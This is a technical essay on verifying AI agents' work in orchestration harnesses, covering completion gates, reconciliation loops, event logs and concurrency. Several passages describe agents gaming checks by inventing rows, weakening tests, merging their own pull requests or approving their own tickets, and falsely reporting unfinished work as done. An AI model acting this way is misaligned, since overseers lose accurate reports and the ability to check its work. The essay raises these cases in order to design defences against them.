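1. Can code decide whether the agent met the requirement?
2. Does the work leave lasting evidence?
3. Does the requirement matter at the boundary between two stages?
4. Could someone delete the sentence from the prompt without losing other information that the agent needs?

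"Make the report elegant" fails the first question, and "consider other explanations before you answer" usually fails the second, so requirements like these stay in the prompt. A gate can ensure that an agent opened a file and wrote an analysis of it, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis may still be wrong.

Most gates test a proxy for what the user wants. For example, code can pass every test and still lack a feature that nobody tested. Retries make a weak proxy riskier, because the agent can learn from each rejection what the gate measures. If the gate only checks that a table has 1,000 rows, an agent that imported 600 customers could pass by inventing 400 more. Comparing each row with the original file would expose the invented ones.

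Gates also take time to write and run, and they sometimes reject good work. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks, succeed at 780, and report about 103 of the 220 failures as done, roughly as in tau2-bench's retail domain. A gate that catches 90% of these false reports would leave about 10, reducing their share of the reports the harness accepts from 12% to a little over 1%. If the gate also rejects 2% of good work, it will hold up about 16 finished tasks, and a person may have to check each one. That is worthwhile if an undetected failure means a customer doesn't get a refund, but it may not be for rough drafts that a colleague will read before anyone uses them.

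## Can regular checks of the environment keep the record correct?

A completion gate checks the table once, when an agent marks the import as done. If a colleague deletes 50 rows an hour later, the record still lists the import as confirmed. The harness has to read the table again to detect the deletion.

### The reconciliation loop

*Reconciliation* means comparing the desired state with the observed state and correcting the difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* illustrates it with a thermostat. The setting is the desired state and the room's temperature is the current state. The thermostat turns the heating on or off to bring the temperature closer to the setting, then measures again.

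Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many computers. Parts of it called controllers each look after one kind of thing. Suppose a user asks for five copies of a web server. The controller responsible for copies repeats this loop:

1. It counts the copies that exist.
2. It subtracts the number the user asked for.
3. If the result is negative, it starts the missing copies. If the result is positive, it shuts down the extra ones.
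4. It writes what it observed into a status field and starts again.

The controller doesn't have to remember its earlier actions. If it crashes after starting one of two missing copies, it counts the running copies again after restarting and starts the one still missing. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, an article about three such systems at Google, explains that these control loops survive failures because they act on observation "rather than a state diagram".

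A harness could treat the import the same way. The desired state is the postcondition from earlier, that every customer in the source file appears in exactly one row. The loop would compare the IDs in the table with those in the file, import the missing customers, and compare again. This works only for tasks with a testable result.

### Reacting to changes or to the current state

An *edge-triggered* program reacts to each change when a message about it arrives. A *level-triggered* program reads the current state and acts on that. According to Kubebuilder's *what is a controller*, the terms come from hardware interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its work to handle an event.

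Suppose one harness keeps a running total of rows from messages, and another counts the rows itself. The message about the second batch gets lost:

| What happens | Rows in the table | Total from messages | Total at the next count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The import adds 600 rows | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| It adds 400 more, but the message is lost | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| A colleague deletes 50 rows | 950 | 550 | 950 |

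The total from messages stays 400 too low no matter how many more messages arrive, because each one only adjusts the previous total. The count is right again at the next reading.

Many designs combine messages with regular checks. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from a book on programming Kubernetes, describes a controller that runs when a message arrives but reads the latest state instead of relying on the message's contents. If a message is lost, the controller catches up when the next one arrives. If no other message follows, its information stays out of date, so Kubernetes controllers typically also reread everything at intervals, for example every five minutes.

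Numbering the messages helps too. The developer jrbowes recommends in slides that a program track the last number it received and reread the full state if one is missing. But the program can't detect a lost message this way until the next one arrives.

### Brooks and dead reckoning

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave similar advice in his paper "Intelligence without Representation". A set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, *Brooks* (2003), summarises it as "Use the world as its own model", which a robot does by continually sensing its surroundings.

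Robots that estimate their position by counting wheel turns show why regular checks matter. The errors in this method, called dead reckoning, add up. If the wheels slip so that each counted metre is really 98 centimetres, the estimate is off by one metre after 50 metres and by two after 100. When the robot detects a landmark that is on its map, it can correct the estimate without working out what caused the error.

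When a harness updates its record only from agents' reports, errors can accumulate. Checking the environment directly, for example by counting rows, lets the harness correct them. But it may have no way to read from the environment how often a task has failed or which emails it has already sent, so it still has to store those facts.

### One tick of Symphony

Symphony, the orchestrator that kept retrying a stuck ticket in an earlier section, applies a reconciliation loop to coding agents. Kotliarskyi and colleagues describe its core aim as making sure that every open task has an agent running in its own workspace, which is a folder on disk. Symphony reads tasks from Linear, an issue tracker. By default, it runs this sequence, called a tick, every 30 seconds:

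1. **Check for stalled agents.** Symphony calculates how long ago each running agent last produced an event. If it was more than five minutes ago, Symphony stops the agent and schedules a retry.
2. **Refresh the tickets.** It asks Linear for the current status of every ticket that has a running agent, and stops agents that should no longer be working.
3. **Check its own settings.** If they are invalid, it starts no new agents on this tick.
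4. **Fetch open tickets** and sort them by priority, then by age.
5. **Start new agents**, up to a default limit of ten at once. It skips tickets that it has already claimed, and tickets in "Todo" that depend on unfinished ones.

If the harness stops agents first, new ones can take their places on the same tick, and invalid settings can't keep an agent working on a cancelled ticket.

The result of the refresh determines what happens to each agent:

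| Linear's answer | What Symphony does |
|---|---|
| The ticket is still active, such as "In Progress" | Keeps the agent running and updates its copy of the ticket |
| The ticket is closed, such as "Done" or "Cancelled" | Stops the agent and deletes the workspace |
| The ticket has another status, such as "Human Review" | Stops the agent and keeps the workspace |
| The ticket is missing from the answer | Stops the agent and keeps the workspace |
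| The request failed | Keeps all agents running and asks again on the next tick |

*Stabilize Symphony Elixir orchestration and policy handling* (frantic-openai, 2026), a change to OpenAI's own implementation, added the rule for missing tickets. Without that rule, an agent whose ticket had vanished could keep working until it stalled.

The same change fixed a fault caused by incomplete data. Symphony requested all the tickets at once, but the response contained at most 50. With 60 agents running, ten healthy agents would have appeared to have no ticket, and Symphony could have stopped them. It now requests tickets in batches of 50 and combines the results. A harness should treat an item as missing only after confirming that it received the whole response.

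### Restarting without a database

Symphony keeps its list of running agents, claims and retry timers in memory, so a crash erases them. According to the *Symphony Service Specification*, it recovers by deleting the workspaces of closed tickets, reading the active tickets from Linear, and starting new agents on those that are eligible. The workspaces of active tickets are still on disk, so a new agent can continue from the files the previous one left.

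This works because the tickets and files exist outside Symphony, but the retry history doesn't. After a failure, Symphony waits 10 seconds before the next attempt, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes. A restart sets the retry count back to zero, so a ticket that has failed many times looks like a new one. To survive a restart, a rule such as "stop after three attempts that change nothing" would need its count stored on disk or in the ticket.

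Before it starts new agents, a restarted harness must also stop any old ones that are still editing files.

### When the harness reads the agent's own claim

Symphony's loop controls whether an agent is running, but to find out whether the work is finished, it relies on the ticket's status, which the agent usually sets. If the import were a Symphony ticket, a false report could spread like this:

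1. The agent imports 600 of the 1,000 rows and sets the ticket to "Done".
2. On the next tick, Symphony reads "Done" from Linear.
3. Symphony stops the agent if it is still running and deletes the workspace, which may contain the log of the failed import.
4. The report ticket no longer depends on unfinished work, so Symphony starts an agent on it during the same tick.

Symphony has read the tracker correctly, but the tracker contains the agent's self-report, so reading it every second would return the same "Done". Polling can help the harness recover from a missed message, but it can't correct a false one.

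Kubernetes avoids part of this problem by using two fields. The *spec* holds what the user wants, and the *status* holds what a controller observed. A ticket has a single status field for both purposes. "Done" can mean that the owner wants no more work done, or that the agent claims to have finished. Symphony is right to obey the first meaning, because a person who closes a ticket expects the agent to stop. But the agent can write to the same field, so its claim to have finished can stop the work even if the owner wants more done.

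*Best Practices when Writing Operators* advises engineers who write Kubernetes controllers to compare the actual state with the spec instead of basing a controller's behaviour on the status field of the object it manages. Rak-n-Rok's *Design Principles*, written for a similar system, requires that a program be able to reconstruct every status by observation. Builders of harnesses can apply the same test by asking which entries they could restore if they lost the record. They could restore "1,000 rows imported" by comparing the table with the file, but they couldn't restore "Done" on a ticket unless someone had defined what "Done" requires.

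### Evidence from outside the agent

For coding work, the harness can read test results from the server that runs them, the merge status from GitHub, and a human reviewer's decision. The workflow file in *opensymphony 1.3.3*, a community version of Symphony, uses all three. The agent must confirm that every check on its pull request has passed before it moves the ticket to "Human Review". A person who approves the work moves the ticket to "Merging", and the agent sets it to "Done" only after GitHub shows the pull request as merged.

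These are good conditions, but the file gives them to the agent as instructions. The agent still reads the evidence and writes the status, so it could misread a failed check or skip the step. Symphony's code could read the merge status itself and treat the ticket as finished only after the merge has happened.

In *Align review-state guardrails with current Linear workflow states*, nmandal proposes enforcing part of this in code, after tickets had moved to review with nothing to review. The code blocks that move unless it finds evidence of work. But it accepts a link to a pull request, a document that mentions one, a related ticket or a branch name as evidence, and an agent can write all of these. To avoid blocking valid work, it also allows the move if an error in Linear's interface makes the check fail. A stricter gate would query GitHub to confirm that the pull request exists and contains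 changes, and would leave the ticket where it is if GitHub didn't respond.

Even evidence from outside can come from the agent if it has enough access:

| Evidence | What it shows | How an agent could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results from a build server | The submitted code passed the tests | By weakening the tests |
| Merge status from GitHub | The change is in the main branch | By merging its own work |
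| Approval in the tracker | The ticket has the approved status | By setting that status itself |

The last two are realistic for Symphony. The *land* skill on skills.sh, a set of agent instructions that originated in Symphony's code, tells the agent to merge a pull request once its checks pass. A merge then shows little beyond the fact that the tests passed, unless GitHub is set to require a person's approval first. Symphony can also give agents a tool that sends arbitrary requests to Linear, so an agent could move a ticket to "Merging" itself. The specification suggests limiting this tool to the relevant project. To protect the approval, a builder would also have to stop the tool from setting the approved status.

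All three kinds of evidence could be in order for the import while the table holds 600 rows. They would show that the import script is sound and that someone approved it, but the harness would still have to compare the table with the customer file to find out whether the script had finished.

### Goals instead of fixed steps

Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that "treating agents as rigid nodes in a state machine doesn't work well". A state machine is a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them. Their early versions only asked Codex to implement a task, although it could also open several pull requests and respond to reviewers' comments. They eventually gave the agents goals and tools instead of strict transitions between stages.

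A harness can leave the steps to the agent and still check the result. A reconciliation loop suits this because it compares the outcome with the goal, whatever route the agent took. This seems to conflict with StateGate, which makes an agent pass a gate after each stage, but fixed stages are still useful where the order matters, such as checking the table before anyone publishes the report.

OpenAI's evidence for its approach is that some teams merged 500% more pull requests in the first three weeks with Symphony. That increase in output doesn't show how many tickets had the wrong status, or how much of the increase came from giving agents goals instead of steps.

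### What polling costs

If a harness checks a fact every *T* seconds, and an error is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, the harness finds the error after *T*/2 seconds on average and *T* seconds at worst. With Symphony's 30-second interval, the average is 15 seconds.

Reading 100 tasks one at a time every 30 seconds takes 100 × 120 = 12,000 reads an hour. Asking for 50 at a time, as Symphony now does, reduces this to 240:

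| Interval | Average delay | Single reads per hour | Batches of 50 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 12,000 | 240 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1,200 | 24 |

Halving the delay doubles the number of reads, which matters more when each read is slow. Reading a ticket's status is quick, but comparing a large table with a file takes longer, and a full set of tests may run for minutes. A harness can therefore poll ticket statuses often and run the slower checks less often, or only after something has changed.

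Frequent checks don't replace a completion gate, which verifies the work before a task is marked "Done". If an agent starts on the report as soon as the import is marked "Done", it could send out the wrong figures before the next row count.

### Adding notifications

Many services can send notifications when something changes. Kubernetes does this through watches, which its *API Overview* describes as efficient change notifications. Notifications are faster than polling and take fewer requests, but they can get lost.

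The table compares three designs for 100 tasks. The assumptions are that each task changes twice an hour, that one in 100 notifications is lost and the rest arrive immediately, and that the harness reads a task whenever it receives a notification about it.

| Design | Single reads per hour | Average delay | After a lost notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll every 30 seconds | 12,000 | 15 seconds | Not applicable |
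| Notifications only | about 200 | Almost none if the notification arrives | The error lasts until the next notification about that task, if there is one |
| Notifications, plus a poll every 5 minutes | about 1,400 | 1.5 seconds | The error lasts 5 minutes at most |

Under these assumptions, notifications combined with slow polling find changes ten times sooner than fast polling does, with about one-ninth of the reads. Notifications alone need even fewer reads, but they are risky for a task's last change. For example, if the message that an import has failed is lost, there may be no later message.

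Symphony's specification has an optional feature that allows the combined design. A web request can trigger an immediate tick, so a small program could send one whenever Linear sends a change notification. The request only makes Symphony read the tracker early. Because it doesn't contain the new status, a duplicate or late notification causes an extra read but can't put a wrong status in the record.

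### Changes and facts that polling misses

A change can begin and end between two readings. If it lasts *d* seconds and readings are *T* seconds apart, with *d* less than *T*, the chance that a reading catches it is *d*/*T*. If an agent makes a file public for 10 seconds and the harness checks every 30 seconds, the harness would miss the change two times out of three. Its record would be correct at every reading, but someone could have downloaded the file between readings.

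Kubernetes benefits from skipping intermediate values. If a user changes the desired number of web servers from five to eight and then to six, the controller can go straight to six. A harness that has to establish what happened, and not just the current state, also needs a history.

Other facts have no source that the harness can read. If an agent sends a letter through a service that doesn't report deliveries, polling can't show whether the letter arrived, so the recorded outcome should stay "unknown".

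### When corrections interfere with the work

A loop that changes the environment can also make things worse. Suppose the import is still running and has reached 600 rows. The loop finds 400 customers missing and imports them, and then the original import adds them too. The loop could create the same duplicates if the count it read lagged behind the writes.

Kubernetes' controller for copies keeps track of how many copies it has just requested, so that it doesn't request them again before they appear. A harness can similarly leave a task alone while an agent holds a lease on it. It should also make its corrections idempotent, as arc42's *reconciliation loops* recommends.

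Symphony's cleanup creates a different conflict when an agent sets its ticket to "Done" before pushing its branch to GitHub. If a tick falls between the two actions, Symphony stops the agent and deletes the workspace, which may hold the only copy of the work. Symphony could prevent this by requiring a merged pull request before deletion or by keeping workspaces for a day after their tickets close.

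The loop can also undo changes that people made on purpose. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* warns that Kubernetes will reverse any edit a user makes by hand to a running copy, and that the user should change the spec instead. In the import example, the colleague may have deleted the 50 rows because those customers asked the company to erase their data. A loop that follows the original customer file would restore the rows every time it ran. The colleague would have to remove the customers from the file too, but may not know that the file controls the table. When a harness finds a difference that none of its agents caused, reopening the task and listing the missing IDs for a person is safer than restoring the rows.

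## What does an event log fix, and what does it leave wrong?

A row count can't show how often the import has failed, so a harness has to record facts like this as they happen. An *event log* is a list of what happened. The harness adds new entries at the end and never changes old ones.

### Computing the state from the log

*Event sourcing* means storing events and computing the current state from them. Fowler's *Event Sourcing* (2005) explains it with a program that tracks ships. The program stores every arrival and departure, and works out each ship's location from those events. If someone deletes the locations, the program can rebuild them by replaying the events. It can also stop the replay at an earlier date to find where the ships were then.

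The state after event number *n* is

*s*ₙ = *f*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ),

where *e*ₙ is the event, *s*ₙ₋₁ is the state before it, and *f* is a fixed rule for updating the state. Programmers call this kind of calculation a *fold*. The same log and starting state always give the same result, because *f* uses nothing else.

For the three tasks in the running example, *f* could have these rules:

- If an agent claims a task, the task's status becomes "in progress".
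- If an agent reports a task as completed, its status becomes "completed" and the next task becomes "ready".
- Any other event leaves the statuses unchanged.

Suppose the import tool inserts only 600 of the 1,000 rows but returns "import complete", and the agent believes it:

| | Event | Create the table | Import the rows | Publish the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness creates the three tasks | Ready | Blocked | Blocked |
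| 2 | An agent claims the table task | In progress | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | The agent reports the table task as completed | Completed | Ready | Blocked |
| 4 | The agent claims the import | Completed | In progress | Blocked |
| 5 | The import tool returns "import complete" | Completed | In progress | Blocked |
| 6 | The agent reports the import as completed | Completed | Completed | Ready |
| 7 | The agent claims the report task | Completed | Completed | In progress |
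| 8 | The agent reports the report task as completed | Completed | Completed | Completed |

The harness only needs to store the events. If it crashes after event 7, it applies *f* seven times and finds that the report is in progress. If someone later asks why the report task started, the state after event 6 shows why the harness started it.

A log also prevents some of the losses described earlier. It could preserve the retry counts that Symphony loses when it restarts and the late progress report that Marcus discarded.

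An event log also reduces the damage that summaries do. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, stores its history as events. When a conversation gets too long, OpenHands adds a summary to the log as another event and keeps the original events. A tool response such as "600 of 1,000 rows inserted" may drop out of the prompt, but a program can still find it in the log.

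Keeping an event log takes little time. In tests with events from 433 coding sessions, saving an event took a median of 0.2 milliseconds, and rebuilding the state of the longest session, with 358 events, took 19 milliseconds. The version of OpenHands with the event log also had fewer failures caused by its own software, 30 per 1,000 conversations compared with 78 for the old version. But the log probably accounts for little of that drop, because most of the errors that disappeared came from network connections between components that now run together.

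### Three agents built on a log

*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) proposes a design in which agents can't write to the project or the log. An agent outputs a structured proposal, such as a change to a file. The orchestrator, which is ordinary code, checks the proposal's format and the agent's permissions. If the proposal passes, the orchestrator changes the file, adds events to the log and recomputes the task list. The command `esaa verify` later recomputes the list from the whole log and checks that it matches the stored one.

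The design was tested on two projects, a web page with 9 tasks and 49 events and a clinical dashboard with 50 tasks and 86 events. Four agents worked on the dashboard at the same time and had finished 31 tasks after about 15 hours. The orchestrator rejected no output in either project, and `esaa verify` found no mismatch. Neither project had a baseline, such as the same tasks in a harness without a log. The results therefore show that the design is feasible, which is all dos Santos Filho concludes, but not that it makes the record more accurate.

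The dashboard's log also contained less independent evidence than the web page's. The web page's design had 15 types of event, including one for each file the orchestrator wrote. The dashboard used only five, on the reasoning that file writes can be inferred from an agent claiming and then completing a task. That inference fails if the agent falsely reports that it completed the task.

Each completion event in the dashboard's log has a field for acceptance results, and all 30 completions passed. In a published extract, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a task 26 seconds after claiming it, with the result "Rules documented: true". The event lists only the agent as its source. If the agent filled in the field, the acceptance result is another self-report, although it looks like a test result.

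An agent's run can't reliably be reproduced by sending the same prompts again, because a language model may answer them differently. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that stores every model and tool response. During a replay, ActiveGraph looks up the stored response to each request instead of calling the model or tool again. This *deterministic replay* reproduces a past run exactly, but a new run of the same task could still go differently.

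ActiveGraph looks up a stored tool response by the tool's name and arguments. A call that counts a table's rows has the same arguments before and after an import but returns a different result, so a harness that copies this method should also match the call's position in the run.

Stored responses let a developer *fork* a run by copying its log up to some event, changing a setting and continuing from there. The fork doesn't copy the environment, though. If a developer forks the example after event 4, the new log contains no import, but the table already holds 600 rows, so the forked agent could import the same customers again. Nakajima acknowledges that a tool still changes the outside world when it first runs, and that only the record of the change replays.

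L3M, a harness from Amazon that Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe, lets only one process write an agent's log. Messages, timers and finished tools put their results in a queue, and the process works through it in passes:

1. It takes everything from the queue and logs whatever is consistent with the existing log.
2. It computes from the log what should happen next, such as a model call.
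3. It saves those decisions to the log.
4. It starts the model calls and tools, which later put their own results in the queue.

L3M saves each decision before acting on it, so a new process can continue the conversation from the log after a crash at any point. Eisenach and colleagues prove that their model of this procedure starts each action only once. Whether the action then takes effect exactly once depends on the tool and the service behind it.

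### Replay repeats a false entry

Every time the harness replays the eight events above, it gets the same false entry it first computed, "Import: completed", while the table still holds 600 rows. This happens because a log preserves what someone recorded, whether or not it was true. In Fowler's shipping example, if a port wrongly reports that a ship has arrived in Hong Kong, the program will put the ship there every time it rebuilds the locations.

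The checks in these systems compare parts of the record with each other:

| Check | What it compares | Result for the false import |
|---|---|---|
| `esaa verify` | The stored task list with one recomputed from the log | Match |
| ActiveGraph's strict replay | The events of a replayed run with the original events | Match |
| A row count | The table with the customer file | 400 customers missing |

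The first two checks can still expose a task list that someone edited by hand, or code that gives different results on different runs. But *ESAA-Conversational*, a later member of the ESAA family, calls the log "the source of truth" (*ESAA-Conversational* (2026)), which is easy to misread. The log is the source of the recorded state, which includes "import complete" whether or not the import finished.

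Replay can repair some wrong records. Suppose event 5 had been "600 of 1,000 rows inserted" and the agent had reported success anyway. The correct number would be in the log, and the fault would be in *f*, which ignores tool responses. A developer could change *f* to use the row count and replay the log, which would mark the import as incomplete. The same change would correct records built from older logs with that mistake. Fowler recommends repairing bugs this way. But if the tool returned "import complete", no change to *f* can recover the number 600, because it isn't in any event.

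### Why a database can trust its log

Databases have relied on logs for decades. In *write-ahead logging*, a database records each change in a log before it changes the data. If it crashes halfway through, it reads the log when it restarts and either finishes the incomplete changes or undoes them.

This works because the database controls the data that its log describes. Every change goes through the log, and the database can rewrite the data if they don't match the log. Event sourcing needs a similar guarantee. In Fowler's program, every change to the stored ships starts with an event.

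A harness has no such control over its environment. A colleague can delete rows without adding anything to the harness's log, and the harness can't take back an email. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), an agent design from Meta, points out that an agent may also run any code a model writes, whereas a database's changes have a fixed structure and a known way to undo or repeat them.

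The import may involve both kinds of log. The database's log can correctly describe 600 inserted rows and protect them from a crash, while the harness's log contains "import complete". Neither log has malfunctioned, since the database carried out the import tool's instructions and the harness stored what it received.

Balakrishnan and colleagues define when an agent's log is consistent with its environment. Let *L*ₖ be the first *k* approved actions in the log, *E*₀ the environment at the start, and *E*ₖ the environment after those actions. The log and the environment are consistent if, for every *k*, faithfully carrying out *L*ₖ on *E*₀ produces *E*ₖ. For example, if the second action is "import 1,000 customers", *E*₂ should have 1,000 customers in the table. If it has only 600, the log and the environment are inconsistent, and the harness can detect this only by reading the table.

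That definition assumes that nobody else changes the environment. When someone else might, the paper compares the environment just before and just after each action. By this standard, the log is still consistent if a colleague later deletes 50 rows, because the import did what it was supposed to do. But the harness's record of 1,000 rows would then be out of date, so a log can pass this test and still give the wrong current state.

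### A crash between the action and its record

Many agent frameworks save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the agent's state taken during a run. After a crash, the framework loads the last copy and continues from there. *Durable execution* instead saves the result of each step, so a restarted program can skip the steps it has finished.

Restate sells software for durable execution. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) illustrates its method with a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and then writes to a database. Suppose the program crashes after sending the email. If the last checkpoint came before the tool started, the restarted program calls the service and sends the email again before writing to the database. Restate's software looks up the saved results of the first two steps and continues with the database write.

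The program could still crash after the mail server accepts the email but before the result is saved. The restarted program would find no result and might send the email again. Eisenach and colleagues state this limit for L3M, where an effect and the record of its result "remain two operations".

Changing the order doesn't close the gap. If the harness acts before it records, a crash between the two can lead it to repeat the action. If it records the action as done before it acts, a crash can lead it to skip an action that never happened. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They caused a crash between the action and its record each time, then let the agent framework recover:

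| Order | Recoveries that repeated or skipped an action |
|---|---|
| Act, then record | 90 of 96 |
| Record, then act | 93 of 96 |

The rates show that neither order is a solution. They are this high because every crash happened in the gap, so they don't measure how often crashes cause trouble in ordinary use.

A harness can at least make the uncertainty visible by writing two entries, an intention before the action and a result after it. After a restart, an intention without a result means the outcome is unknown. OpenHands looks for such unmatched actions after a crash. Rebuilding the state and searching for them took 32 milliseconds in the longest session.

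The harness still has to find out what happened. It can check a postcondition, or resend the request with its original idempotency key if the service accepts one. The agent framework may not do this automatically. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensured a tool call takes effect exactly once.

LogAct's recovery method uses both the log and a new check of the environment. In one test, an agent had to compute a checksum for each of 2,000 folders, and the researchers stopped it because it was too slow. A recovery agent read the intentions in the log, which contained the code the first agent had been running. It then opened the output file, found 1,184 finished lines and processed the remaining 816 folders. The agent used the log to find the right file, but it got the number of finished folders from the file. This was a single run, and counting lines doesn't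 show that the checksums in them are correct.

### Separating claims from observations

The example's log went wrong at event 6 because *f* treated an agent's statement as a fact about the table. To avoid this, the harness can give each event a type and a source:

| Type | Source | Example | What the harness does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The agent or harness that requests an action | "Import 1,000 customers" | Treats the outcome as unknown |
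| Tool response | The tool | "Import complete" | Checks the table |
| Claim | The model | "The import is finished" | Checks the table |
| Observation | A query fixed in the harness's code | "600 customers found, 400 missing" | Updates the authoritative state |

StateGate uses the term *authoritative state* for the record that agents can't write to. Only observations can change this record. The rule covers facts about the environment, so the harness can still record its own decisions directly, such as which agent it gave a task to.

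Parts of this scheme already exist. LogAct assigns each entry a type, such as intention or result, and controls which components can add or read each type. A harness could use the same control to stop agents from adding observations. Each ActiveGraph event records the component that produced it and the event that triggered it. OpenHands also stores a source and a time with each event, but it uses "observation" to mean a tool response, so "import complete" would count as an observation.

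With these types, the log of the import could look like this:

| | Time | Type | Source | Content | Import | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Intention | Agent | Import 1,000 customers | Unconfirmed | Blocked |
| 2 | 10:04 | Tool response | Import tool | "Import complete" | Unconfirmed | Blocked |
| 3 | 10:05 | Claim | Agent | "The import is finished" | Unconfirmed | Blocked |
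| 4 | 10:05 | Observation | Harness's query | 600 customers match the file, 400 are missing | Incomplete | Blocked |
| 5 | 10:06 | Intention | Agent | Import the 400 missing customers | Incomplete | Blocked |
| 6 | 10:08 | Tool response | Import tool | "Import complete" | Incomplete | Blocked |
| 7 | 10:09 | Observation | Harness's query | All 1,000 customers match the file | Confirmed | Ready |

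The false statements are still in the log, where a developer can use them to find the fault in the import tool, but they no longer trigger the report's release. Replaying this log gives the right state because the log contains the reading that the other one lacked.

The harness has to assign the types by who produced the content, not by how it arrived. A subagent's final message is therefore a claim, and so is a status field that a model sets.

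Each observation also needs two times, one for when the query read the table and one for when the harness recorded the result. The events in Fowler's program have a similar pair. Suppose a slow query reads the table at 10:07 and finds 400 customers missing, but its result arrives at 10:10, after a newer reading has found them all. If *f* ignores any observation with an earlier read time than the one it would replace, the import stays confirmed.

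For work that no query can check, such as a design review, the log should keep showing it as a claim. For the import, *f* should count an observation as confirmation only if it tests the full postcondition.

### Correcting an entry without deleting it

Suppose the harness used the original log and found the missing customers only after event 8, when the report was already public. If it changed event 6 and replayed the log, the resulting state would show the import still in progress, and nobody could have started the report. But the report is on the website, so the edited log would replace one false entry with another. It would also hide why the harness released the report.

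Fowler compares an event log to a bank account, whose balance follows from its entries. Bookkeepers usually correct a mistake by adding an entry that offsets it, and a harness can do the same:

| | Type | Source | Content | Import | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Observation | Harness's query | 600 customers match the file, 400 are missing | Incomplete | Published |
| 10 | Correction | Harness | Event 6 was false, and the report relied on it | Incomplete | Published, needs correcting |

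The correction has to change what the harness allows next. In ESAA, a completed task can never return to an earlier status, and a defect leads to a new repair task. This preserves the history, but an import wrongly marked "done" would keep that status. Later tasks could then start while 400 customers are still missing, unless the orchestrator makes those tasks wait for the repair.

The harness should also look for other errors that came from event 6. ActiveGraph's links between events would help it trace the release of the report task and the actions that followed. But a link to the triggering event doesn't cover everything the model read. An email's claim of "1,000 customers" might come from an older message in the prompt. L3M recomputes the model's view of the conversation from the log, so a program could list every later model call whose prompt included event 6. Some of those calls wouldn't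 have used the event, but the list would narrow the search for wrong emails and notes.

The same log can help explain the 50 deleted rows. If a later query finds only 950 customers, the harness adds that observation to the log and looks for an earlier intention that could account for the loss. If there isn't one, the cause may be a person, another program or a side effect of a tool.

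## What happens when several agents change the same environment?

A harness can log a correct observation and still take the wrong action, because another agent may change the environment before the observation is used. Labelling each event with its source doesn't prevent this, since the observation was correct when it was recorded.

### A correct reading that goes out of date

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describe two coding agents that share a folder. Agent A is writing a feature in `main.py` that uses a function from `utils.py`. Agent B is tidying up `utils.py`:

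| | Agent A | Agent B | Name of the function in `utils.py` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads `utils.py` and finds `f_A` | | `f_A` |
| 2 | Works out its new code | Renames the function | `func_A` |
| 3 | Saves `main.py`, which calls `f_A` | | `func_A` |

Both agents did their tasks correctly, but A acted on a *stale read*, so `main.py` now calls a function that doesn't exist. If A reports that its code uses `f_A` from `utils.py`, A is being honest, and the log contains a tool response that supports the claim.

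A *lost update* happens when one agent overwrites another's change. Suppose agent A speeds up one function in `utils.py` while agent B fixes a bug in another. Both start from the same version and save the whole file. If B saves last, A's improvement disappears, because B's copy never contained it. A's report of success was true until B saved. An editing tool that replaces only the changed lines would prevent this loss, but B would still be working from an outdated copy of the file.

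A harness's own record can also lose updates. If two agents mark different tasks as completed in the same file at once, one update may be lost, leaving a dependent task blocked. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) found that a file-based task tracker lost simultaneous writes, while an append-only log stored in Git lost none. With the shared log, the proportion of work that repeated a teammate's fell from 78% to 0%.

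### Why slow models make this worse

An ordinary program may read a value and write a result within milliseconds. An agent's model can spend minutes between the two. Suppose other agents change a file at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that it changes within *t* minutes of a reading is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). Agents also read widely, and Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, note that they often search whole repositories. The last column therefore gives the chance that at least one of ten such files changes:

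| Time between reading and writing | One file | Ten files |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| 10 seconds | 1.7% | 15% |
| 2 minutes | 18% | 86% |

An agent that has read ten files and thought for two minutes should expect at least one of those files to be out of date, though not every change matters.

### Serializability, locks and version checks

Database engineers call a run of overlapping work *serializable* if its result matches what the agents would have produced by running one at a time, in some order. The run that broke the program was not serializable, because its result matches neither order. If A had finished first, B could have updated the call in `main.py` along with the rename, and if B had finished first, A would have read the new name.

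Serializability covers only interference between agents. If one agent works alone, imports 600 of 1,000 customers and reports success, the run is still serializable.

*Two-phase locking* enforces the standard by making agents wait. An agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and holds them until it finishes. B couldn't rename the function until A had saved `main.py`. The wait could last many minutes, and locks can also cause deadlock. If both agents have read a file and both want to change it, each waits for the other to release its shared lock.

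*Optimistic concurrency control* lets agents work without locks and checks for conflicts before their changes take effect. A common form gives each file or table a version number that goes up with every change, and accepts a write only if the version is unchanged since the agent's reading. Suppose two agents both discover that the customer import stopped at 600 rows:

| | What happens | Version | Rows |
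|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A finds 400 customers missing | 7 | 600 |
| 2 | Agent B finds the same 400 missing | 7 | 600 |
| 3 | B asks to import them if the version is still 7, and the database accepts | 8 | 1,000 |
| 4 | A asks to import them if the version is still 7, and the database refuses | 8 | 1,000 |
| 5 | A reads the table again and finds nobody missing | 8 | 1,000 |

The check also covers a case missed by fencing tokens, the numbers that show which agent's lease is newest. If A's request had arrived before B's, the database would have accepted it and refused B's, and the table would still hold 1,000 rows.

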